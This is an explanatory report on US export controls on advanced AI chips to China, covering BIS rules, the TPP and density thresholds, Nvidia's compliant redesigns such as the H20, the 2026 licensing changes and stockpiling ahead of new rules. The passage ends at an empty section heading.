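# US Export Controls on AI Chips to China: How Rules, Workarounds and New Rules Follow One Another

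## How US export controls on AI chips work

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The rules have changed many times, often because a vendor or a buyer had found a way around the previous version. For example, in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a license for any chip that was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American market leader, then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly and so no longer met both conditions. In October 2023 BIS removed the speed of data exchange from the test (National Law Review, 2023), so the A800 needed a license too.

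### Why AI needs these chips, and who supplies them

Training an AI model mostly consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. AI chips suit this work far better than ordinary processors because they run thousands of small calculations at once, while an ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions quickly. The largest models are too big for one chip, so developers connect thousands of them. A fast chip still wastes much of its speed if data arrives too slowly from its memory or from other chips. US rules have therefore restricted chips at various times based on their computing performance, their memory and their connections to other chips.

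NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) argues that general-purpose computing "has run its course." NVIDIA sells the alternative, so the claim warrants some skepticism, but its customers evidently agree. NVIDIA (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, 106 percent more than a year earlier, and attributed much of the demand to AI laboratories and startups.

Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design most of the AI chips on the open market. Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own clouds. Nvidia and AMD don't manufacture their own chips. They hire foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, and have nearly always used TSMC in Taiwan for their most advanced products. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. The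 buyers are cloud companies and AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in China.

A government can therefore restrict access to AI chips by regulating only a handful of firms. The leading designers are American and directly subject to US law. Although TSMC and the Korean memory makers are not, they depend on American design software and machines, and the US government claims jurisdiction on that basis.

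Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. Its appeal is that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are files that can cross a border in seconds. Chips are physical objects with prices and serial numbers. Very few factories make them, they end up in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, and customs officers can stop them at a port.

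Refusing exports is one form of compute governance. Governments can also approve trusted users in advance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), data centers in certain countries can receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment if their operators adopt security measures and pass a government review. Governments can also monitor who rents computing power, or require chips to report their location. One weakness of compute governance is that a chip's owner can let someone in another country use it over a network. Another is that the hardware does not show whether it is training a model for a weapons laboratory or an online retailer.

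### BIS and its stated aims

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so primarily through the Commerce Department. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes this authority in the background to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision on the withdrawal of one of the chip rules.

The act also lets BIS move quickly. Other US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, hear comments and wait before the rule takes effect. BIS is exempt from those steps, and it relied on the exemption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For the chip controls, it has usually issued "interim final rules," which take effect before BIS collects comments. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect the day it was released. BIS received 43 relevant comments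 on that rule and answered them a year later, in the rule that replaced much of it.

Other parts of the government sometimes write the rules that BIS issues. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had written its November 2026 rule and directed the work on it.

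The official aim of the controls has always been security. The October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization (including nuclear weapons development), intelligence work and surveillance. Its examples include radar, jamming, faster battlefield decisions, hypersonic missiles and the tracking of citizens. BIS did not limit the controls to known military buyers because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which seeks to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. BIS argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which products are meant for a forbidden use.

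Later rules kept these aims and added to them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put more emphasis on AI models because models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. BIS also said it was taking a "calibrated approach" that would not undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. By December 2024, the controls also targeted China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry, as BIS stated in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it justified the change by citing the security benefits of US leadership in AI, and it set conditions meant to give American customers priority.

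These aims call for different rules. A weapons laboratory probably needs far fewer chips than a company that trains leading AI models, so a control meant to deny chips to the laboratory has to stop nearly every shipment, while a control meant to slow China's AI industry can still work if many chips get through. The official texts mostly concern the military. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader effort, since October 2022, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. This broader reading fits the rules better, since a license requirement for a whole country applies to online retailers as well as the army.

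### The legal tools

The controls start from the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive type of product a numbered entry. In October 2022 BIS added entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Entry 3A090 describes chips by their performance rather than by company or model, so it can cover a new chip the day it goes on sale but not a slightly slower one. Since 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works with.

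Some chips are classified under a different entry because of other features, such as encryption. To control these chips too, BIS added paragraphs to nine other entries in 2023, covering items with the performance described in 3A090 or 4A090. In December 2024, it expanded 3A090 to include certain types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

An entry on the list restricts exports only once BIS attaches a license requirement to it. The requirement for 3A090 first covered shipments to China and transfers within China, so a company in Shanghai also needed a license to transfer a controlled chip to a company in Beijing. BIS expected about 1,600 more license applications a year. There were few exemptions, one of which let suppliers continue repairing equipment that had reached its owner lawfully.

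In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement to many more countries and added a headquarters test, which depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent company is based rather than where the chip goes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, summarized this as a worldwide license requirement for companies from Macau or from any country under a US arms embargo. China is one of the embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license for a chip that a Singaporean company could buy without one. Since November 2026 BIS has required licenses for Singapore as a whole, except for certain buyers with US headquarters.

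How much a license requirement restricts sales depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, which for most sellers amounts to a ban. BIS adopted this policy for most 3A090 applications in 2022, but it reviewed applications case by case for chipmaking items bound for factories in China owned by American or certain allied companies. Since January 2026, it has also reviewed chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, under conditions, for buyers in China. These chips still require a license. The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a parent company in China may have a better chance of getting a license than its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

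An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with a product. The October 2022 rule contained one for supercomputers in China, which BIS defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A replacement part that could normally go to China without a license needs one if it is for such a machine. The control's weakness is that it depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of the use, which a buyer can hide. BIS expected the new end-use section to produce five more license applications a year, compared with the 1,600 from the control list. In November 2026 it used the same kind of control against data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

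The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. It covers organizations that, based on specific evidence, act against US security or foreign policy interests or pose a significant risk of doing so. One example in the 2022 rule is China's National University of Defense Technology. According to BIS, the university used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the agency believed supported nuclear weapons work.

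A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. In October 2023 the committee added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all. Because the list names specific organizations, a listed firm can try to avoid the controls by acting through an affiliate. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies. It later suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

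Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, so these controls would achieve little if they applied only within US borders. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The version for AI chips in the 2022 rule has two conditions. First, the chip must meet the 3A090 performance test and be made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from them. Second, the seller must know that the chip, or a computer containing it, is bound for China. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan needs a US license if it meets both conditions, even if it never enters the United States.

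BIS wrote a similar rule for Chinese supercomputers and a third for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The third rule applies based on whether one of these organizations takes part in the deal. BIS said it went this far because many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made in other countries, so more conventional controls "would not effectively limit the U.S. contribution" to Chinese advanced computing.

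The tools overlap. An Nvidia H100 bound for a large enough supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, one of the 28, would need a license because of the chip, because of the supercomputer and because of the customer.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without issuing a new rule. In an "is informed" letter, the agency tells the company that a particular export now needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of forbidden use or diversion, meaning the movement of a lawfully exported product to a forbidden destination or user. BIS rarely uses these letters, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022).

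At the start of the chip controls, the US government notified Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The notice came on August 26, 2022, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD also disclosed restrictions.

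In July 2023 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions outside China, including parts of the Middle East. On April 9, 2025, it told the company that the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, needed a license too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). These letters let the government act quickly, but each one binds only the company that receives it until BIS writes a general rule.

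### The rounds by date

A round is one rule change and the adaptation that follows it. A rule can have several dates, because its release, publication, effective date and compliance deadline may fall on different days. BIS published the October 2023 rule on October 25, and it took effect on November 17. The December 2024 rule took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with its HBM controls.

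One rule was abandoned between its effective date and its compliance date. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations, and it added a control on the weights (the learned numerical contents) of certain advanced AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 13 as the rule's effective date and May 15 as the general compliance date. On May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule (GAO's summary gives this date, but a footnote gives May 12). Most of the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026. Another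 BIS rule from January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, put new checks on chip manufacturing and outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule.

The later entries in the table draw on Fortune (2025) for the H20 licenses and on Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) for the May 2026 guidance.

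| Date | Official change | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2022 | Notice to Nvidia: A100 and H100 need a license for China and Russia | Tightened | WorldECR |
| October 7, 2022 | Entry 3A090, license requirement for China, presumption of denial | Tightened | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 25, 2023 (in force November 17) | New performance test, more countries, headquarters test | Tightened | Bureau of Industry and Security |
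| December 2, 2024 | Controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment | Tightened | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 13, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide license requirement | Tightened | Hogan Lovells |
| April 9, 2025 | Notice to Nvidia: H20 needs a license for China | Tightened | NVIDIA |
| May 13, 2025 | Announcement that Commerce will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosened | GAO |
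| August 2025 | H20 licenses for some Chinese buyers; plan for a 15 percent government share | Loosened | Fortune |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Loosened | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 31, 2026 | Guidance that the headquarters test still applies worldwide | Tightened (clarification) | Crowell & Moring |
| November 19, 2026 | License requirement for data centers serving Chinese companies; five more countries | Tightened | Morrison Foerster |

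Two of the labels need a caveat. The May 2026 guidance added no new requirement. It confirmed that the 2023 headquarters test still applied, which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had left in doubt. The August 2025 loosening was not based on a published rule. Fortune reported that the first H20 licenses had come in July and that the administration announced its plan for a 15 percent share in August. At the end of August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the government had still not published a regulation to implement the plan, and the company had booked no H20 revenue from China for the quarter.

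## Chips redesigned to stay below the performance limits

Entry 3A090 specifies how fast a chip may be before it needs a license, so designers can aim just below that point. Nvidia has done this repeatedly, with the A800 and H800 after the October 2022 rule, the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D after the October 2023 rule, and later a few chips based on its newer Blackwell architecture. Most of these chips fit the limits so closely that simple arithmetic shows which limit shaped each one.

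### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule set two limits, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured arithmetic speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation, and set the limit at 4,800. It measured communication speed by adding up the data a chip could exchange with other chips in both directions, excluding connections to memory, and set the limit at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

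Bit length is the number of binary digits that a chip uses for each number. Halving it makes the numbers less precise but lets a typical AI chip do about twice as many operations per second. Multiplying speed by bit length makes the formats comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its highest score counts, and BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. BIS does not count the gain from "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline figures often include that gain, and those that do have to be halved.

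Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying that by 16, the operation's bit length, gives 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. The A100's NVLink connections, which join it to other Nvidia chips, carry exactly 600 GB/s, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the computer adds another 64 GB/s. BIS evidently set both limits to cover this chip.

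The A800 does arithmetic as fast as the A100, so it also scores 4,992. But its NVLink speed is only 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*, and the ordinary connection brings the total to 464 GB/s. The A800 therefore met only one of the two conditions for requiring a license, so it didn't need one.

The H800 shows more clearly how much performance the rule still allowed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplied by 16, that is 15,832, more than three times the limit. Nvidia kept this speed in the H800 but cut the NVLink speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Adding 128 GB/s for the connection to the rest of the computer brought the total to 528 GB/s, below the limit on transfer speed. Chinese companies needed a license to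 buy an A100, but they could buy an H800, with three times the A100's arithmetic speed, without one.

Slower links lengthen the training of large models, because developers split the work among many chips that exchange results at every step. An exchange that takes one second over the A100's links takes one and a half over the A800's, and the H800 needs two and a quarter times as long as the H100. But chips can calculate while data is in transit, so a well-written training program slows down by much less than these ratios. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly reported having learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips inside them.

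The 2022 wording covered any chip "programmable to have" the faster links, so Nvidia could not use the cheaper method of selling an ordinary A100 with a software restriction that the buyer could remove. When the A800 appeared in November 2022, Nvidia said that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

### The 2023 limits

In October 2023 BIS removed the communication test from 3A090. (In one answer to a commenter it still wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the new control text contains no such test.) It kept the figure of 4,800 for arithmetic but gave the measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and a stricter definition:

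TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each operation, the basic step of AI arithmetic, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The published speed normally includes that factor already, so one can multiply it directly by the bit length to get TPP. BIS adds up the TPP of all processing units on the chip.

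The stricter definition addressed commenters' complaints that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operation". It also specified which bit length to use. The 2022 rule used the largest bit length of any input or output, although an 8-bit multiplication can produce a 32-bit result. Since 2023, the rule has used only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

BIS also introduced a second measure:

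Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all advanced chips, count toward the area. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older, planar process.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal parts. Each part would have a TPP of about 3,958, below 4,800, and four of them together could do the work of an H100. But each would have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be about 19.4, the same as the H100's.

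BIS used the two measures together to define two tiers, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for the next group. The tiers apply to data center chips as follows.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to below 3.2 | Density 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
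| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The A800 and H800 now fell under 3A090.a because of their TPP alone. BIS created a license exception for chips under 3A090.b. A seller had to notify the agency before shipping such a chip to China, and the agency then had 25 days to review the sale with other departments and could refuse it.

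The limits still allowed very small chips. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of 1,583 and need no license at any density. Buyers would have to connect ten times as many chips, each with its own memory, and BIS presumably relied on that expense to deter them.

Under the limits in the table, the best choice for a large data center chip is a TPP just below 2,400. That requires a density under 3.2 and so more than 750 square millimeters of silicon, which fits on a single die. Nvidia was already making a suitable die for the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimeters. A TPP just below 4,800 requires a density under 1.6 and so more than 3,000 square millimeters. Chipmaking machines can print only about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, so that chip would need four large dies.

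### The H20

Samples of Nvidia's answer were available within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* gives the H20 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 296 trillion, which is the 8-bit figure. Both lead to the same result:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

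The H20 belongs to neither tier because its TPP is 32 below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2. With a TPP of 2,400, it would have belonged to 3A090.b, where any density from 1.6 upward is enough. That limit corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to a Chinese engineer's blog (arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023)). The H20 performs 148 trillion. According to the same blog, the rule left room for chips with little computing power and fast data transfer, such as the then-rumored H20.

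Nvidia made the H20 by switching off parts of a large chip. It has 41 percent fewer cores than the top version of the H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The missing cores explain only part of the drop in AI performance. On their own, they would leave the H20 with about 584 trillion operations per second, so the remaining cores must run at roughly a quarter of their normal speed on AI arithmetic. The 28 percent lower performance in the headline comes from a single synthetic test, which probably makes little use of the matrix multiplications that TPP measures.

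The H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 when both are measured without sparsity, a ratio TweakTown also gives. Comparisons of the two chips are often wrong. Tom's Hardware, for example, lists 148 trillion operations per second for the H20 and 1,979 trillion for the H100, which suggests a thirteenfold difference, but only the H100 figure includes sparsity.

Tom's Hardware doubted that it made commercial sense to cut down an expensive flagship chip when Nvidia already had the older, cheaper A30, which was faster than the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic. The export limits may explain the choice. The A30 performs 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,640 and puts it in 3A090.b. To sell the A30, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and risk a refusal. It could normally sell the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, without asking permission.

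The density limit made the H20 wasteful to produce. At the H100's full density, a TPP of 2,368 takes about 122 square millimeters of silicon, but Nvidia used 814. Disabled circuits keep the density low because they still count as die area, but Nvidia has to pay for them. The H20 was evidently still worth selling at around $12,000, the price given by Wccftech. Buyers were paying largely for its memory and links.

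### Why the H20 runs models well but trains them slowly

Neither rule limited a chip's memory. The 2022 communication test expressly excluded memory connections, and after October 2023 there was no limit on links to other chips either. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory running at 4.0 terabytes per second. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second, though Guru3D gives the H100's memory speed as 3.6. The H20 also matches the H100's NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's.

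Fast memory matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does only about two operations with each weight.

When a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights serves a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes of weights to generate each token. This takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. The 140 billion arithmetic operations per token take about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of one on the H100. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading from memory. The H20 generates at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48, even though the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

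That is an advantage of 19 percent, close to a contemporary estimate. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that one of the new China chips outperforms the H100 by more than 20 percent at running language models.

The H20's advantage depends on how a company uses the chip. A chip that serves many users at once can read the model's weights once for all of them, but the amount of arithmetic grows with each user. In the example above, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and beyond about 44 the H100 is faster. Real systems must also read each user's conversation from memory, which favors the H20. Processing a long prompt favors the H100, because the chip can work on all its tokens together.

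Training is a more extreme version of the case with many users. The chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so its speed depends on how fast it can do arithmetic, and a developer needs almost seven H20s to replace one H100. At Wccftech's price, they would cost about $80,000. TweakTown lists 400 watts for each H20, so together they would draw around 2.7 kilowatts, against at most 700 watts for the H100. The fast links make such a cluster technically workable, and the limits in 3A090 did not prevent it. The separate end-use control on supercomputers in China could still require a license for H20s if the seller knew that they were going into a large enough cluster. The controls made training more expensive per unit of computing, but not impossible for a rich company.

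### The L20 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia introduced two smaller data center chips, the L20 and L2, alongside the H20. The L20 uses the AD102 die from Nvidia's gaming cards and has 48 gigabytes of slower memory. It performs about 119.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,912. Spread over 609 square millimeters, that is a density of 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. This density limit constrained the L20, not the TPP limit of 4,800 that Guru3D links to its reduced speed. The L2 is smaller still, and its TPP of about 1,544 is below the 1,600 at which the density limit begins to apply.

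The RTX 4090D, a gaming card, falls under a separate BIS exemption. Entry 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. It needed no license under the 2022 rule because it lacks fast links to other chips, but under the 2023 rule Nvidia had to at least notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia cut the number of cores by 11 percent, which lowered the TPP to about 4,708, and sold the result in China as the 4090D.

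The 4090D has a density of about 7.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. Its status therefore depends on the seller's intentions, but the buyer decides whether to put it in a gaming computer or an AI server. BIS seems to have recognized this problem, since it asked the public how to distinguish such chips more precisely from those useful for training large models.

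In the table, TPP and density come from the manufacturers' speeds without sparsity. The last two columns show whether the general limits required a license for China.

| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink speed | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | None | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | License | License |
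| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | None | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | None | None |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | No NVLink | None | None |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | No NVLink | None | License or notification |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 7.7 | No NVLink | None | None |

### Whether a compliant redesign is a loophole

Patel and colleagues wrote that they had expected the October 2023 rule to close every conceivable loophole, but that Nvidia had still found a way around it. Tom's Hardware made the same charge in its headline, *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. BIS used similar language about the earlier chips. It presented the 2023 package as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and described the density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds".

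The vendor replies that it obeyed a published limit, and legally this seems right. BIS chose the numbers, printed the formulas and told companies which brochure figures to use. US export law forbids actions intended to evade the rules, but the government responded to the A800 and the H20 with new restrictions and, as far as is publicly known, no penalties. BIS made Nvidia's point itself in another context, when a commenter argued that good corporate compliance programs made further controls unnecessary. The agency replied that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written."

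The critics' better argument is that a chip like the H20 exists only to get under the limit. Nvidia makes it by disabling most of one of the most valuable dies in the world, which nobody would do without the rules. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that enabled AI, she would restrict its export the next day. On this view, the published limit is only an example of what the government wants to stop, and a company that treats it as a design target is acting in bad faith.

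It would be hard to run a control on that basis, though, because companies need to know what they may sell. The H20 remained exempt for more than a year after Raimondo's warning, until the government began requiring a license for it. A limit is also partly meant to permit sales below it, and those sales pay for American research. A competent vendor will design the best chip that any numerical limit allows.

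The more important measure is how much of the work the rule was meant to prevent can still be done on the best legal chip. By that measure, "loophole" is a fair word for the A800 and H800. They matched the restricted chips' arithmetic speed, and BIS conceded that chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training.

The H20 is harder to classify as a loophole. BIS explained the 2023 limits mainly in terms of training, for which the H20 is weak. But the same rule also mentions China's "deployment" of AI models as a concern, and the H20 could match or beat the chip it replaced at deployment. Nvidia exploited BIS's choice to measure only arithmetic, more than any careless drafting. The 4090D hardly qualifies as a loophole, since BIS deliberately exempted gaming chips below 4,800.

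### Later designs and the limits of 2026

The H20 notice of April 2025, later reversed, finally restricted chips by memory bandwidth, the feature that had made the H20 attractive. Nvidia disclosed that the notice applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

Nvidia's next designs used the Blackwell architecture. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* describes the B20, a reduced version of the B200 with NVLink, and the B40, also called the 6000D. The B20 does not appear to have gone on sale. The 6000D went on sale in 2025 with ordinary graphics memory in place of high-bandwidth memory. Press reports put its memory speed at 1,398 GB/s, just under an unpublished limit of 1,400 GB/s that the US government had reportedly set. Demand was weak, and in September 2025 Chinese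 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying it. A stronger design, the B30A, would have offered about half the computing power of Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, but the White House declined to allow its sale that November.

In January 2026 the government made chips for buyers in China eligible for case-by-case license review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Whether a chip needs a license still depends on the limits in 3A090.

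Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so 1,979 trillion without it:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

This is the same TPP as the H100's, because the two chips differ mainly in their memory. The H200's memory runs at 4,800 GB/s, and the chip is about a quarter below both limits. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of roughly 20,919, which is less than half a percent below the limit. Its memory runs at 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, and its memory runs at about 8,000 GB/s. It exceeds both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

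A tariff from the same week supports this arithmetic. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it applies to imported chips in two narrow ranges: a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H200 fits the lower range and the MI325X the higher one, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names both chips as covered. The government set these 2026 limits to fit chips that were already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the government's limits.

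The Bureau of Industry and Security defines memory bandwidth in a way that accounts for some redesigns. It counts bandwidth to all memory, whether beside the processor or elsewhere on the board, except memory that the chip reaches over its links to other chips. That counts as link bandwidth instead. The January rule sets no limit on link bandwidth, so a designer could in principle move memory traffic to those links.

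The license conditions leave little reason to design a chip specifically to stay below the limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports to China may not exceed half of what the vendor has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. A chip made only for China has no American sales from which to calculate that allowance. Applicants must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, whereas the older rules relied on the manufacturer's brochure. Chinese buyers also have less reason to want a redesigned chip like the H20 if they can get a license for the H200, which has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed and faster memory.

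Since November 2026, BIS has also applied TPP to whole data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the new license requirement covers data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies and have a combined TPP above 12,000,000, equivalent to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s.

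## Stockpiling and the delay between one rule and the next

Nvidia can sell a redesigned chip freely only until a new rule restricts it. Chinese buyers often learn of a coming rule months before it takes effect, and they use the time to stockpile chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on how Chinese AI labs obtain restricted hardware, says this recurs whenever buyers expect a new restriction.

Officials discuss a restriction, which the press often hears about, then draft it, negotiate over the text and publish it. It takes effect immediately or some weeks later. With each step, buyers can be more certain of what is coming but have less time to get the goods shipped.

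Huawei, Baidu and several startups began buying more high-bandwidth memory from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected US controls, according to a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post (2024). When the story appeared in early August, US officials planned to announce the controls that month, but they did not do so until December 2. Fortune (2024) reported a few days beforehand that the rule would cover this memory. Exporters had until December 31 to comply, so buyers had almost five months after the Reuters story to stockpile.

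A source told Reuters that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the first half of 2024. That figure includes both memory that went straight into new chips and memory that was stored. Most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which Asia Times places two generations behind the most advanced type. Huawei and Baidu needed it for their own AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules*.

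### The A800 and H800 in 2023

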